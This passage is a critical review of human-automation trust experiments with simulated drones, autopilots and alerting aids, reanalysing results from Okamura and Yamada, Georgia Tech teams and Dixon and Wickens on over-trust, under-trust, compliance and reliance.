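For the verbal group, this gives 0.86 × 0.63 + 0.50 × 0.37 ≈ 0.73. For the group without cues, it gives 0.86 × 0.22 + 0.50 × 0.78 ≈ 0.58. The formula also predicts 0.63, 0.65 and 0.63 for the visual, audio and cartoon groups, and each prediction is within about 0.01 of the result. There is no sign that the cues made people look at the photographs more carefully. A group that inspected every checkpoint by hand would be expected to score about 86%.

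Despite the 12-point gap, the differences in accuracy among the five groups were not statistically significant. The test compared all five groups at once, and one group's better accuracy is harder to detect when the other four are similar. The gap between the verbal group and the group without cues is about twice its standard error. That would be borderline evidence if the researchers had planned only this comparison, but it is weaker because this is one of ten possible pairs.

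In the storm, the verbal group's sensitivity (d′) was 0.92, significantly higher than the 0.38 of the group without cues. Okamura and Yamada therefore concluded that the cue improved performance as measured by d′ but not by accuracy. Because the manual rates predict the accuracy figures so closely, the improvement in accuracy is probably real too, but too small for an experiment of this size to confirm.

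The values of d′ are hard to interpret on their own. An unbiased detector that is right 90% of the time has a d′ of nearly 2.6, but Okamura and Yamada report 1.8 for the drone in good weather. A bias towards reporting "clear" doesn't explain the difference. If 30% of checkpoints have potholes, a detector with a d′ of 1.8 can be right at most 84% of the time, whatever criterion it uses.

The participants' values are low in the same way. In good weather, the group without cues was right 86% of the time. An unbiased detector with that accuracy would have a d′ of about 2.2, but the group averaged 1.36, probably because there were so few checkpoints. Six checkpoints contain about two potholes, and after the usual corrections for hit rates of 1 and false-alarm rates of 0, even a perfect score on two potholes and four clear roads gives a d′ of only about 2. The reported values can therefore be used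 to compare groups that inspected the same checkpoints, but they don't show how close participants came to the best possible performance.

### Two changes of weather

The second experiment also tested under-trust. Okamura and Yamada recruited 70 people through Yahoo! Japan and had each of them inspect 24 checkpoints in three blocks of eight. Half had good weather, then a storm, then good weather again (ABA), while the other half had a storm, then good weather, then another storm (BAB). The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% of the time in a storm. The reported d′ of 2.35 for good weather is the value for an unbiased detector that is right 88% of the time.

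All participants again had the reliability indicator. Some also got the verbal cue, which had been the most effective cue in the first experiment. The program used the same sentence for under-trust and over-trust.

All 70 participants finished, so this experiment doesn't have the problem of the 78 exclusions. They took about nine minutes on average, less than half the time allowed, so a tight deadline can't explain why they used the drone in the storm.

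The table shows the manual rates.

| Weather | Cue | People | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | None | 17 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Good, storm, good | Verbal | 18 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Storm, good, storm | None | 21 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Storm, good, storm | Verbal | 14 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

The first two rows repeat the main result of the first experiment. When a storm followed good weather, participants without cues hardly changed their behavior, while those with cues went from 19% manual inspection to 50%. Okamura and Yamada tested the change in each group separately. In a rough direct comparison based on the published figures, the manual rate rose 26 percentage points more with cues than without them, with a standard error of about 12 points. Together with the larger gap in the first experiment, this is good evidence that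 the verbal cue makes people rely less on the drone in a storm that follows good weather.

But when participants began in a storm, the cue made no visible difference. The manual rate was 0.45 with cues and 0.46 without them, even though the program showed a cue at half of the third to fifth checkpoints. The cue may mainly help people abandon a habit. Participants who began in the storm had not first watched the drone succeed at eight checkpoints, and without any prompting they inspected by hand far more often than those who had. The instructions may also have contributed to this difference. According to Okamura, participants who started in good weather read that the drone's reliability was "almost perfect, close to 100%", while those who started in the storm read only that the automatic inspection was accurate. With 14 people in one group and 21 in the other, a moderate effect of the cue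 could also have gone unnoticed.

Participants without cues eventually adjusted. Those who began in a storm inspected 46% of its checkpoints by hand, then 32% in good weather and 63% in the second storm. The last figure was significantly higher than the other two. Okamura and Yamada suggest that 16 checkpoints had been enough for participants to learn how the drone behaved. Participants with cues inspected 71% in the second storm, only slightly more. So the cue may speed up learning that would happen anyway, at least for operators who meet more than one storm. Participants in the ABA order met only one, so their results can't test this.

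### Performance in the second experiment

Okamura and Yamada also concluded that participants with cues performed "better and more robustly". In the ABA order, d′ fell from 1.67 in the first block to 1.02 in the storm for participants without cues, and only from 1.46 to 1.29 for those with them. Only the drop without cues was statistically significant. But the drops differed partly because the group with cues happened to do worse in the first block, in good weather, so its score had less room to fall.

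Okamura gives slightly different values in his dissertation, 1.12 without cues and 1.25 with them. These values reduce the advantage during the storm from 0.27 to 0.13, which is smaller than its standard error. In the BAB order, participants with cues had a higher d′ in the first storm, at 0.88 against 0.53. More manual inspection can't explain this difference, because the two groups had almost the same manual rate. The difference could also easily be due to chance.

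A large benefit was unlikely. In the separate test of manual skill, 32 people were right 79% of the time in the storm. Increasing the manual rate from 0.28 to 0.50 should therefore raise overall accuracy from about 58% to 64%, or about half an extra correct answer per block of eight checkpoints.

### Did the cue correct under-trust?

Under-trust should appear in the second block of the BAB order, when the storm ends and some participants keep inspecting by hand. The manual rate fell from 0.46 to 0.32 without cues and from 0.45 to 0.22 with them. Only the drop with cues was statistically significant, and Okamura and Yamada took this to mean that only the participants with cues corrected their under-trust.

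This inference is a well-known mistake. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find a significant change in one group but not in another, and conclude that the first change is larger without comparing the two. *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used* reports that this method can mislead up to half the time when a treatment has no effect, instead of the 5% that researchers usually accept. For example, if everyone improves a little with practice, one group's improvement may reach significance while the other's just misses.

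The published test results allow a rough version of the missing comparison, because they imply standard errors of about 0.10 for the drop without cues and 0.09 for the drop with them. The drops differ by 0.09, with a standard error of about 0.13, so the experiment can't distinguish a useful effect on under-trust from no effect.

It is also unclear how many participants were under-trusting the drone. In good weather, people scored 83% on the test of manual skill, only five points below the drone. Okamura says that half of the 32 people inspected in each kind of weather, but the statistical test treats the results as 48 separate scores, apparently three from each person. Scores from the same person tend to be alike, so the drone's small advantage is less certain than the test suggests. The storm result doesn't have this problem, because the gap there is 29 points.

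Under-trust also did these participants little harm. Someone who inspected every good-weather checkpoint by hand would expect to lose about five percentage points of accuracy and some time. Reducing the manual rate from 0.32 to 0.22 would improve accuracy by about half a percentage point. Participants therefore had little reason to correct the error and could hardly have noticed it. A fairer test of under-trust would use a drone that is much better than its operator.

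### Why the indicator did not correct over-trust

Okamura and Yamada were surprised that so many people kept using the drone while the indicator showed that its reliability had collapsed. In earlier studies, people had calibrated their trust better when they could continuously see how reliable or confident a system was. The change in weather was also hard to miss, since participants could see the screen go dark and hear thunder.

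In their account of the first experiment, Okamura and Yamada explain this with a model in which a person perceives a change, understands it, predicts its consequences and then adapts. They suggest that participants without cues saw the indicator fall but didn't work out what it meant for the inspections. A cue right after a poor choice made the connection easier. They add that participants might have learned what the indicator meant themselves in a longer experiment, which fits the later result for people who faced a second storm.

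Okamura and Yamada give another explanation in their account of the second experiment. People recalibrate only when they get new evidence, but they can't get it until they change what they are doing. Okamura and Yamada argue that a cue can break this circle. Their explanation fits under-trust better than over-trust, because an operator who keeps pressing "Auto" still sees the drone's mistakes.

The screen didn't show participants how well people could inspect the dark, blurred photographs by hand, and they might reasonably have doubted that the 75% average in the instructions applied in a storm. But participants who inspected by hand did as well in the storm as in good weather. Some people may therefore have believed the indicator and still pressed "Auto" because they underrated themselves, which a better display of the drone's reliability wouldn't correct.

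Many participants may also not have looked at the indicator. They were steering with the cursor keys, and the indicator sat in a corner of the screen. Fukuchi and Yamada cite this indicator's failure as a reason to think people pay less attention to information that is always on display. Okamura and Yamada didn't record where participants looked, so they can't distinguish people who didn't look at the indicator from people who read it and did nothing.

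Some participants reacted before the cues began. The 116 people in the first experiment made 504 manual inspections over 15 checkpoints. Based on the group averages, about 116 of these were in good weather and 284 at checkpoints 10 to 15, which leaves about 104 for checkpoints 7 to 9, at the start of the storm. That is a manual rate of 0.30, compared with 0.17 in good weather. The darkness, thunder and indicator together seem to have led a minority of people to switch to manual inspection, though far fewer than should have.

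Constantly displaying the indicator didn't correct most people's over-reliance during their first storm after good weather. It may still have had some effect, but every group in both experiments had the indicator, so the results can't show whether it did.

### Did people recalibrate or obey?

Okamura and Yamada describe the change in behaviour as trust calibration. But participants had only two buttons, and just after pressing one they received a verbal cue that their choice might not be a good idea. A participant could respond to the cue by pressing the other button without changing her opinion of the drone.

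The researchers did not ask people in either experiment how much they trusted the drone. Okamura mentions a questionnaire after the second experiment but gives no answers from it in his results. Some later writers have overlooked this. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* credits the cues with improving trust as well as team performance, although the researchers measured only choices and correct inspections.

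Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 studies, including the first pothole experiment, and raised two doubts. People may rely on automation because they want less work, whatever they think of it. Spotting potholes in a simulator also carries so little risk that it may not require much trust. The second doubt is serious under Lee and See's definition of trust, but less so under Okamura and Yamada's.

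One result suggests that participants did more than obey the cues. In the ABA order, those with cues returned to automatic inspection after the storm, and their manual rate fell from 0.50 to 0.22. The program would have shown cues to anyone who kept inspecting by hand, but cues appeared at only 19% of the third to fifth checkpoints after the sky cleared, so most people had apparently switched back with little or no prompting. Someone who had learned only that pressing "Auto" brought a warning would have kept pressing "Manual" until that brought a warning too.

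These participants evidently linked their choice to the weather. But they might have adopted a simple rule, such as "inspect by hand when it's dark", without judging how often the drone was right. An experimenter could test this by asking them to estimate the drone's reliability before and after the storm, or by switching off the cues and introducing a new condition, such as fog. People who had learned to check the indicator would adapt to the fog, while those who had learned a rule about storms might not.

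Okamura knew that people might simply follow instructions, so for a later experiment with an autopilot, he kept the message indirect so that people would reconsider their decision. Indirect wording probably helps less when there are only two options, because rejecting one means choosing the other.

### The missing control for timing

Okamura and Yamada's main claim is that cues work because the program shows them only when it detects miscalibrated trust. To test this, they needed a group that saw the same cues at other times, such as at random checkpoints or throughout the storm, but neither experiment had one. They compared cues with no cues and credited part of the difference to the timing.

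The comparison with the indicator has the same weakness. The indicator was always visible and described the drone, while the verbal cue appeared occasionally and criticised the participant's choice. If the verbal cue worked better, the reason could be its timing, its content or both. The triangle and the cartoon followed the same timing rule as the verbal cue but produced poor results, which suggests that content mattered a good deal.

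A simpler program might have worked just as well. The detection algorithm can identify over-trust only if it is given the information that people inspect better than the drone in a storm. A simpler program could tell operators this once, when the thunder starts, without monitoring their choices. The detection algorithm is useful only if it corrects those choices more effectively than such an announcement, or equally well with fewer interruptions. In their later study, Fukuchi and Yamada compared selected cues with randomly timed ones, but they used a different task and a different method of deciding when to show a cue.

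## Flying experiments: when operators take over from the autopilot

A pothole inspector chooses one method at each checkpoint, so a program can judge each choice separately. But an operator who shares the controls with an autopilot can steer for two seconds, let go and steer again. A researcher has to decide how much manual flying counts as choosing to fly manually before she can call that trust or distrust. Okamura and Yamada adapted their detection rule to this problem in their third experiment, which Okamura describes in his dissertation. Okamura and Yamada (2020) also reported on a real-time navigation task in the journal *IEEE Access*.

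### The course and the autopilot

Participants flew a simulated drone on a screen, along a course 10 km long and 10.4 metres wide. The course had three parts with identical bends and climbs. The weather was good in the first and third parts and stormy in the second. During the storm, the screen went dark and blurry, and the researchers distorted the position data that the autopilot received, so it often strayed.

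The autopilot flew the drone unless the participant pressed the left or right cursor key. It took back control 1.5 seconds after her last key press. She could change only the heading, because the autopilot always handled the pitch and the drone did not roll. An indicator at the bottom of the screen showed the autopilot's current reliability. Participants were told that they had 15 minutes and that a more accurate flight would earn a better score.

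Okamura and Yamada recruited 36 people and randomly assigned them to fly with or without verbal cues. Four people strayed too far from the course to finish, which left 17 without cues and 15 with them. To measure manual capability, the researchers asked another 20 people to fly the whole course by hand.

### Turning key presses into a yes-or-no choice

Every 0.12 seconds, the program recorded a 1 if the autopilot was flying and a 0 if the participant was. It then averaged the last 100 records, which cover 12 seconds:

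B = (number of the last 100 records that show the autopilot flying) / 100

If B was above 0.5, the program treated the participant as relying on the autopilot, and otherwise as choosing manual control. It then applied the same two inequalities as in the pothole task. For example, if the autopilot has flown for 42 of a participant's last 100 records, B is 0.42 and the program classes her as flying by hand. In good weather, when the autopilot flies better than she does, the program infers under-trust and displays a message that her choice might not be appropriate, while in the storm it displays no message.

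Okamura chose 12 seconds to suit the bends in the course. A window of this length filters out a single brief correction, but it also makes the program slow to detect a real change. When someone who has been flying entirely by hand leaves everything to the autopilot, the program still counts them as a manual pilot for about six seconds. A drone that covers 10 km in 15 minutes travels nearly 70 metres in that time.

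The 1.5-second delay before the autopilot resumes matters more, because each key tap counts as at least 1.5 seconds of manual flight. Four well-spaced taps fill half of the 12-second window, so a participant who makes them gets the same label as one who steers continuously. The label is accurate about who had control, but a few taps are weak evidence that the participant thinks she flies better than the autopilot.

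### What participants did

Success in this table presumably means keeping the drone on the course.

| | Good weather | Storm | Good weather again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot success | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Manual success (20 other people) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Manual rate without cues | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Manual rate with cues | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The autopilot flew better than the participants in good weather but worse in the storm. Participants without cues flew by hand about two thirds of the time before, during and after the storm, and the differences among these three rates were small enough to be due to chance. Participants with cues flew by hand significantly more during the storm than before or after it.

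As in the pothole experiments, the two groups need to be compared directly, which the published statistics allow only roughly. When the storm began, the manual rate rose 21 percentage points more with cues than without, with a standard error of about 8 points, which is fairly good evidence that the cues mattered. When the storm ended, the rate fell 14 points more with cues, but this difference is less certain because its standard error is also about 8 points.

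In good weather, participants with cues left the autopilot alone more often than those without, but the two groups behaved much alike in the storm. The program also displayed cues more often in good weather, 38% of the time in the first part and 30% in the third, compared with 10% in the storm. The cues mainly discouraged participants from interfering with the automation, whereas in the pothole task the cue mainly discouraged people from using it.

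Okamura judged that the cue had a milder effect than in the pothole task. He suggested that reading a sentence while steering takes too much attention, and that a tone or a symbol might work better. This is reasonable, but he tested only the verbal cue.

### How far the drone strayed

The researchers measured performance by cross-track error, the distance between the drone and the centre line of the course. These are the averages for the whole flight:

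| Who flew | Average error |
|---|---|
| Participant and autopilot, without cues | 3.51 m |
| Participant and autopilot, with cues | 2.39 m |
| Participant only | 3.06 m |
| Autopilot only | 2.72 m |

The difference between the groups with and without cues has a p-value of 0.06 after correction for multiple comparisons, and about 0.02 without it. A test of all the groups together found no significant difference. The evidence that cues improved the flying is therefore only suggestive. With 32 people, the size of any improvement is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 2 metres.

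Okamura's dissertation makes the effect look much larger than it was. It gives Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations, as 2.77. But the t value of 2.49 that he reports for the same comparison, with groups of 17 and 15, implies

d = 2.49 × √(1/17 + 1/15) ≈ 0.88

The standard errors of the two averages give almost the same answer. With a d of 0.88, about four in five people with cues would have flown more accurately than the average person without them, compared with nearly everyone if d were 2.77. The printed 2.77 may be a copying error, since the same number appears elsewhere in the dissertation as the t value of a different test. The same section still has placeholder letters where the average flight time should be.

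### When sharing control is worse than not sharing it

Participants without cues strayed further than the autopilot did alone, and further than people who had no autopilot. They flew by hand 64% of the time. If the error depended only on whether the participant or the autopilot was flying at each moment, their average would have been about 2.9 metres, between the averages for the autopilot alone and for people without one.

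In the pothole task, a wrong answer at one checkpoint doesn't make the next photograph harder to judge, but in flight, whoever takes the controls starts from the drone's current position and heading. A participant who swerves to correct a small drift and then lets go may leave the autopilot with a bigger error than the one she noticed. She may also take over in the most difficult places. The experiment can't show whether either happened.

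It is also uncertain whether the pattern is real. The uncued group's error was about two standard errors above the autopilot's, but less than one above that of a separate group of volunteers who flew by hand. It is safer to conclude that participants without cues gained nothing from being able to intervene, and probably did worse than if they had never touched the keys.

The manual rates don't explain why the group with cues did better. Combined with the success rates in the first table, they predict 82% success without cues and 83% with them. Unlike in the first pothole experiment, the cues may have changed when people took over or how sharply they steered, or the group with cues may have contained better pilots. Cues began in the first part of the course, so the main flight had no stretch without cues on which to compare the two groups' skill. Their scores on the 3 km practice flight could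 have provided that comparison.

Okamura and Yamada conclude that well-timed cues promote trust calibration more effectively than displaying a system's reliability. But as in the pothole tasks, both groups in the flying experiments had the reliability indicator, so the results show only what cues add to it.

### Why participants under-trusted the autopilot

Participants in the pothole experiments tended to rely on the drone too much, but those in this experiment took over too often, even while the indicator showed that the autopilot was highly reliable. Okamura attributes this to the drone's visible drift. In the questionnaire after the flight, 40% of participants said they had taken over when they thought the drone was about to leave the course. He infers that the drone's behavior affected their trust more than the indicator did.

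Drift is far easier to notice than a mistake in classifying a photograph, because the operator can continuously see the autopilot wandering towards the edge of the course. The operator also sees small errors that the autopilot is about to correct.

Intervening was also easier in the flying experiments. A manual inspection took five seconds longer than an automatic one, while a flying participant only had to tap a key, and the autopilot took over again by itself. Flying participants also had no other task. Okamura acknowledges that a real autopilot frees people for other work, and he proposes adding a second task to future experiments. Some of what the program counted as under-trust might disappear if steering meant neglecting that task.

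### Is an early takeover distrust or prudence?

The detection rule compares the operator's skill with the autopilot's average reliability in the current weather, but the operator decides whether to take over at a particular moment, when she can see where the drone is. As an invented example, suppose the drone comes close to the edge of the course in 10% of 12-second stretches and leaves the course in half of those. In the other 90%, it leaves the course only 2% of the time. The autopilot's overall success rate is then 93%, but its success rate near the edge is 50%, so an operator who can keep the drone on course 80% of the time from there should take over. She can do this even if her trust in the autopilot matches its reliability.

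This defence justifies some takeovers but not a manual rate of 0.67. The prudent operator in the example would fly by hand about a tenth of the time, far too little to trigger a cue. To reach two thirds, she would have to step in during many stretches that the autopilot would have completed safely. That might be sensible if leaving the course were disastrous and needless corrections did no harm, but the uncued group's errors suggest that such corrections did some harm.

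When a participant takes over early and steers the drone back to the centre, neither she nor the researcher sees whether the autopilot would have recovered. She may count the episode as another near miss and become even quicker to intervene.

In a simulator, the researcher could find out what the autopilot would have done without the takeover, by saving the drone's position and heading at that moment and rerunning the flight from there with the autopilot in control. If the autopilot usually left the course in the reruns, participants were good at spotting trouble. If it usually recovered, they were taking over too early. Asking participants at each takeover how likely the drone was to recover would show whether they misjudged the autopilot or deliberately chose to be cautious.

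### Operators who did not take over

At the Georgia Institute of Technology, some operators made the opposite mistake and left an autopilot in control as it flew into danger. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024) studied a simulated surveillance flight off a coast. The operator sat in a mock-up of an aircraft cabin and classified ships while an automated pilot flew. Hostile ships damaged the aircraft if it flew within their weapons' range. Although the simulated aircraft was crewed, the operator's job was similar to a drone operator's because she supervised the flying and could redirect the aircraft by clicking on a map.

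The researchers compared two kinds of automated pilot. The "Waypoint" pilot followed a fixed search pattern, and the operator had to steer it around hostile ships. The "Collision Avoidance" pilot steered around them itself, using a method called a control barrier function. For each ship, the program calculates

h = (distance to the ship)² − (weapon range)²

which is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the edge of the weapon's range. The program limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens to zero as h does, so the aircraft can approach the edge but not cross it. Among the steering commands that satisfy this limit for every ship, the program picks the one closest to the intended route.

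When there were many fast ships, sometimes no command satisfied every limit. The autopilot then kept flying into weapon range without warning the operator. The aircraft took damage if the operator didn't reroute it, and Agbeyibor and colleagues describe this failure to reroute as over-reliance.

The researchers recruited 28 people with an average age of 23. *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, with 27 people in the analysis. Each person flew eight missions, one for each combination of four kinds of automated pilot and two levels of difficulty. The easy missions had 10 ships moving at 5 knots, and the hard ones had 20 ships moving at 15 knots. Most participants had no experience of flying or of AI.

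In easy missions the aircraft took almost no damage with either the Waypoint or the Collision Avoidance pilot. In hard missions it took less damage with Collision Avoidance, apart from the failures, and the results varied less from person to person. The missions also took longer, by up to 20% according to a later paper by Jimenez Cortes, Coogan and colleagues.

The researchers also tested situation awareness, the operator's grasp of her surroundings, with one question after each mission. In hard missions, 19 of 27 participants (70.3%) answered correctly with the Waypoint pilot and 12 of 27 (44.4%) with Collision Avoidance. Agbeyibor and colleagues report a p-value of 0.014 for this difference. Eye trackers showed that participants looked at the control station just as much with either pilot, so they don't seem to have stopped watching the screen.

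However, the comparison has a serious flaw, because Agbeyibor and colleagues list different questions for the two pilots. In hard missions, they asked operators flying with the Waypoint pilot how many red targets had appeared, and those flying with Collision Avoidance which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. The second question may just be harder. The drop in awareness is consistent with much earlier research on people who supervise automation, but this experiment adds little evidence unless the questions were equally difficult.

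### What the takeovers and interviews show about trust

The Georgia Tech researchers logged how many waypoints each operator set, which was their closest measure of takeovers. Operators set the most waypoints with a "Collaborative" pilot, which could refuse their requests, and the fewest with the Waypoint pilot and a fourth pilot that suggested search routes for approval. The overall difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051).

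These counts are a poor measure of trust. With the Waypoint pilot, steering around hostile ships was part of the operator's job, so a click may have been routine steering. With the Collaborative pilot, which participants found the most frustrating, an operator might click again because the pilot had rejected her first request. A few people continually overrode the search pattern because they preferred to choose their own.

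In interviews, most participants said that in real life they would trust the automated pilot with general navigation but would hesitate to do so close to hostile ships. Those who had experienced a failure said they trusted it less afterwards. Agbeyibor and colleagues conclude that these participants calibrated their trust more appropriately. Participants' distinction does match where the system failed. But trust can fall too much or too little after a failure, and the researchers neither fixed the failure rate in advance nor asked participants to estimate it. Questionnaire ratings of trust showed no relationship with damage or mission time.

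A missed takeover also doesn't show that an operator believed the autopilot was infallible. In the hard missions, the operator was classifying 20 ships, and the autopilot looked the same whether or not its safety mechanism had failed. She may have trusted it the right amount but had no attention to spare. Okamura and Yamada's participants, by contrast, had one task and could watch every wobble. This difference suggests that workload and the visibility of errors strongly affect when people take over, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much each factor contributes.

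### Later work at Georgia Tech

The group later studied a version of the control barrier function that changes its safety margins according to how attentive the operator is. According to the abstract of Agbeyibor's doctoral thesis, in Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Richard Agbeyibor* (2025), this version improved safety while keeping missions efficient. It responds to inattention without having to estimate how much the operator trusts the system.

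Another study from the group suggests that people also override automation because they don't understand it. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each fly one aircraft in a surveillance game while an automated teammate flew another. Participants could let the teammate set its own priorities ("Auto"), set those priorities themselves, or override it by telling it exactly where to fly. Before the four main rounds, a third read a six-page description of the teammate, a third practised with it, and a third received only basic instructions.

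All three groups spent more than 70% of the time setting priorities. The group that had read the description used override the most and Auto the least. The group that had practised used Auto more, especially in the first two rounds. Six people in the other two groups said they had hesitated to use Auto because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment once the rounds counted. A researcher who saw only their button presses might have recorded distrust, although these six had hardly seen Auto at work.

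Seven participants sent the teammate so many waypoints that they neglected their own aircraft, often took heavy damage, and in some cases failed the round. Others sent no commands in any of the four rounds. Across all participants, the level of control had no significant effect on the team's score. Bowers and colleagues designed the game without an obvious best strategy. Because the better option at each moment is unknown, researchers can use the time spent in override to learn how people prefer to work, but not to judge whether they trust the teammate too little.

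## Experiments with alerts: false alarms, misses and trust that spreads between drones

An operator flying a mission can't also watch every gauge and patch of airspace. In many simulators an automated aid monitors them and alerts her when it detects a target, a fault or an impending collision. She decides whether to act on each alert and how much to check for herself while the aid is silent.

Compliance means acting on an alert, and reliance, in the narrower sense, means not acting when there is no alert. Yamani illustrates both with a smoke detector in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, a talk on NASA-supported research. People comply with the detector when they leave the building because it sounds, and rely on it when they stay inside because it doesn't.

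### Two aids with the same reliability

An aid that is right 60% of the time may err mostly by raising false alarms or mostly by missing faults, depending on how much evidence the designer requires for an alert. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested one aid of each kind. This table scales their counts to 100 events, half of which are faults.

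| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Fault, alert (hit) | 50 | 10 |
| Fault, silence (miss) | 0 | 40 |
| No fault, alert (false alarm) | 40 | 0 |
| No fault, silence (correct rejection) | 10 | 50 |
| Correct overall | 60% | 60% |
| Alerts that are genuine | 50 of 90 (56%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Silences that are correct | 10 of 10 (100%) | 50 of 90 (56%) |

The aids also have the same sensitivity, with a d′ of about 1.5 after the half-count correction. They differ only in their criterion.

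The overall figure of 60% is little use to an operator who has just heard an alert. She needs to know how often alerts are genuine and, when the aid is silent, how often silence means that all is well. With the false-alarm-prone aid, she should check the gauge only after an alert. With the miss-prone aid, she should act on every alert at once but keep glancing at the gauge while the aid is silent. An operator who understands both aids perfectly will therefore comply more with the miss-prone one and rely more on the false-alarm-prone one.

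People do adjust in this direction. A meta-analysis in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) found that operators more often accepted alerts without checking when a larger share of alerts was genuine (regression coefficient 0.74). They also more often accepted silences without checking when a larger share of silences was correct (0.89).

### The drone missions behind the model

Meyer distinguished compliance from reliance in 2001. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) used the distinction to model how drone operators depend on alerts. They ran two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, including some licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone through a series of mission legs, searched for targets and monitored the drone's systems for failures.

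When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. According to the model, this difference comes from where operators direct their attention. Operators who doubt the alerts respond slowly to real failures, while those who doubt that no alert means no failure keep looking at the gauges and neglect the search for targets. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance with alerts and reliance on their absence are relatively independent.

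Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, used an eye tracker to test whether attention moved this way. Each of the 39 student pilots faced ten system failures over nine mission legs. The false-alarm-prone aid produced three false alarms and one miss, and the miss-prone aid produced three misses and one false alarm. The researchers described both aids as 60% reliable. They told pilots which kind of error to expect but not how often.

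In this table, "busy" means that the pilot was inspecting a target through the drone's camera.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond to a failure, busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges, busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Viewing time spent on the gauges, not busy | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
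| Small ground targets found, not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

The pilots' behavior fit the model both after alerts and in their absence. After an alert, pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges as quickly as those with the perfect aid, while pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took four times as long. When there was no alert, pilots with the miss-prone aid spent more time on the gauges than pilots who had no aid, and found fewer ground targets.

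When pilots were busy, they did worse with either unreliable aid than with no aid. Wickens and colleagues note that earlier work had estimated that such aids stop being useful below about 70% reliability.

Under-trust is one possible explanation for the slow responses. If the nine failures that the false-alarm-prone aid didn't miss all set off alerts, then 9 of its 12 alerts (75%) were genuine, which is better than its 60% label suggests. Yet busy pilots with this aid missed more than half of the failures. They may have thought the alerts were less reliable than they were, an understandable mistake after hearing only a dozen. They may also have decided to finish with the camera first, since reporting on targets was their main job.

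The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each group had about ten pilots, and the difference in detection between the two unreliable aids only just reached significance in what appears to be a one-sided test. The evidence on how quickly pilots looked at the gauges is stronger (p = 0.004 across the four groups). But the figures for pilots without an aid are inconsistent, because they show pilots responding to a failure after 11.5 seconds but first looking at it after 19. The two measures probably cover different sets of failures. This casts some doubt on the researchers' estimate that pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid spent about seven extra seconds checking the gauges once they had looked.

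### Do false alarms also reduce reliance?

If compliance and reliance were fully independent, false alarms would affect only what operators do after an alert. Dixon and colleagues tested this with 32 students, who did a tracking task instead of flying a drone. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and also watched a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The researchers split them into four groups, with no aid, a perfect aid, or one of the two unreliable aids in the first table. Each unreliable aid made 32 errors over 80 trials, compared with four in the eye-tracking experiment.

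Students with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with 93% of genuine alerts and 35% of false ones, or about 67% of all alerts. Those with the miss-prone aid agreed with every alert. When the aid gave no alert, students agreed with it about 92% of the time if it was prone to false alarms and 48% if it was prone to misses.

Students took 0.4 seconds to respond to a genuine alert from the miss-prone aid and 1.7 seconds to respond to one from the false-alarm-prone aid. Those without any aid took 0.9 seconds to report the same failures. Students usually agreed with genuine alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid, but their slower responses suggest that they read the gauge first.

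The false-alarm-prone aid also made students worse at the joystick task before any alert had sounded. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone aid and roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups. The gap between the two unreliable aids could be due to chance, but the gap between the false-alarm-prone aid and the perfect one is too large to be. Students were evidently watching the gauge while the false-alarm-prone aid was silent, even though it never missed a fault.

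Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations. Frequent alarms may disrupt concentration. False alarms are conspicuous and annoying, so they may lower trust in the aid as a whole, including when it stays silent. Or students may have been checking the gauge in advance so that they could judge the next alert faster. The researchers doubt the last explanation because these students took longer to decide.

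The experiment's design makes previewing more plausible than the paper suggests. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. A student who glanced at the gauge in the fourth second may have been preparing for an alert that was almost certain to come, rather than doubting the aid's silence. An operator whose aid sounds twice a day doesn't have that reason to check the gauge.

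The result also doesn't hold everywhere. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, an experiment on air-traffic alerts, more false alarms lowered compliance but improved performance on the other task.

### Making both kinds of error equally noticeable

A false alarm interrupts the operator, but she may never notice a miss. Operators might therefore respond differently to aids prone to false alarms and aids prone to misses only because they notice more of the false alarms. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, removed this difference by making both kinds of error equally noticeable.

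In their experiment, 68 people monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Yamani, a co-author, lists four versions of the aid. One was always right, and the other three were right 70% of the time. Of those three, one leaned towards false alarms, one towards misses and one, presumably, towards neither. Participants filled in two trust questionnaires, and the researchers recorded compliance and reliance in the narrow sense.

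Participants trusted every aid that made errors less than the perfect one, and their trust grew during the experiment only with the perfect aid. False alarms and misses lowered trust by similar amounts, but compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid and reliance was higher with the false-alarm-prone one.

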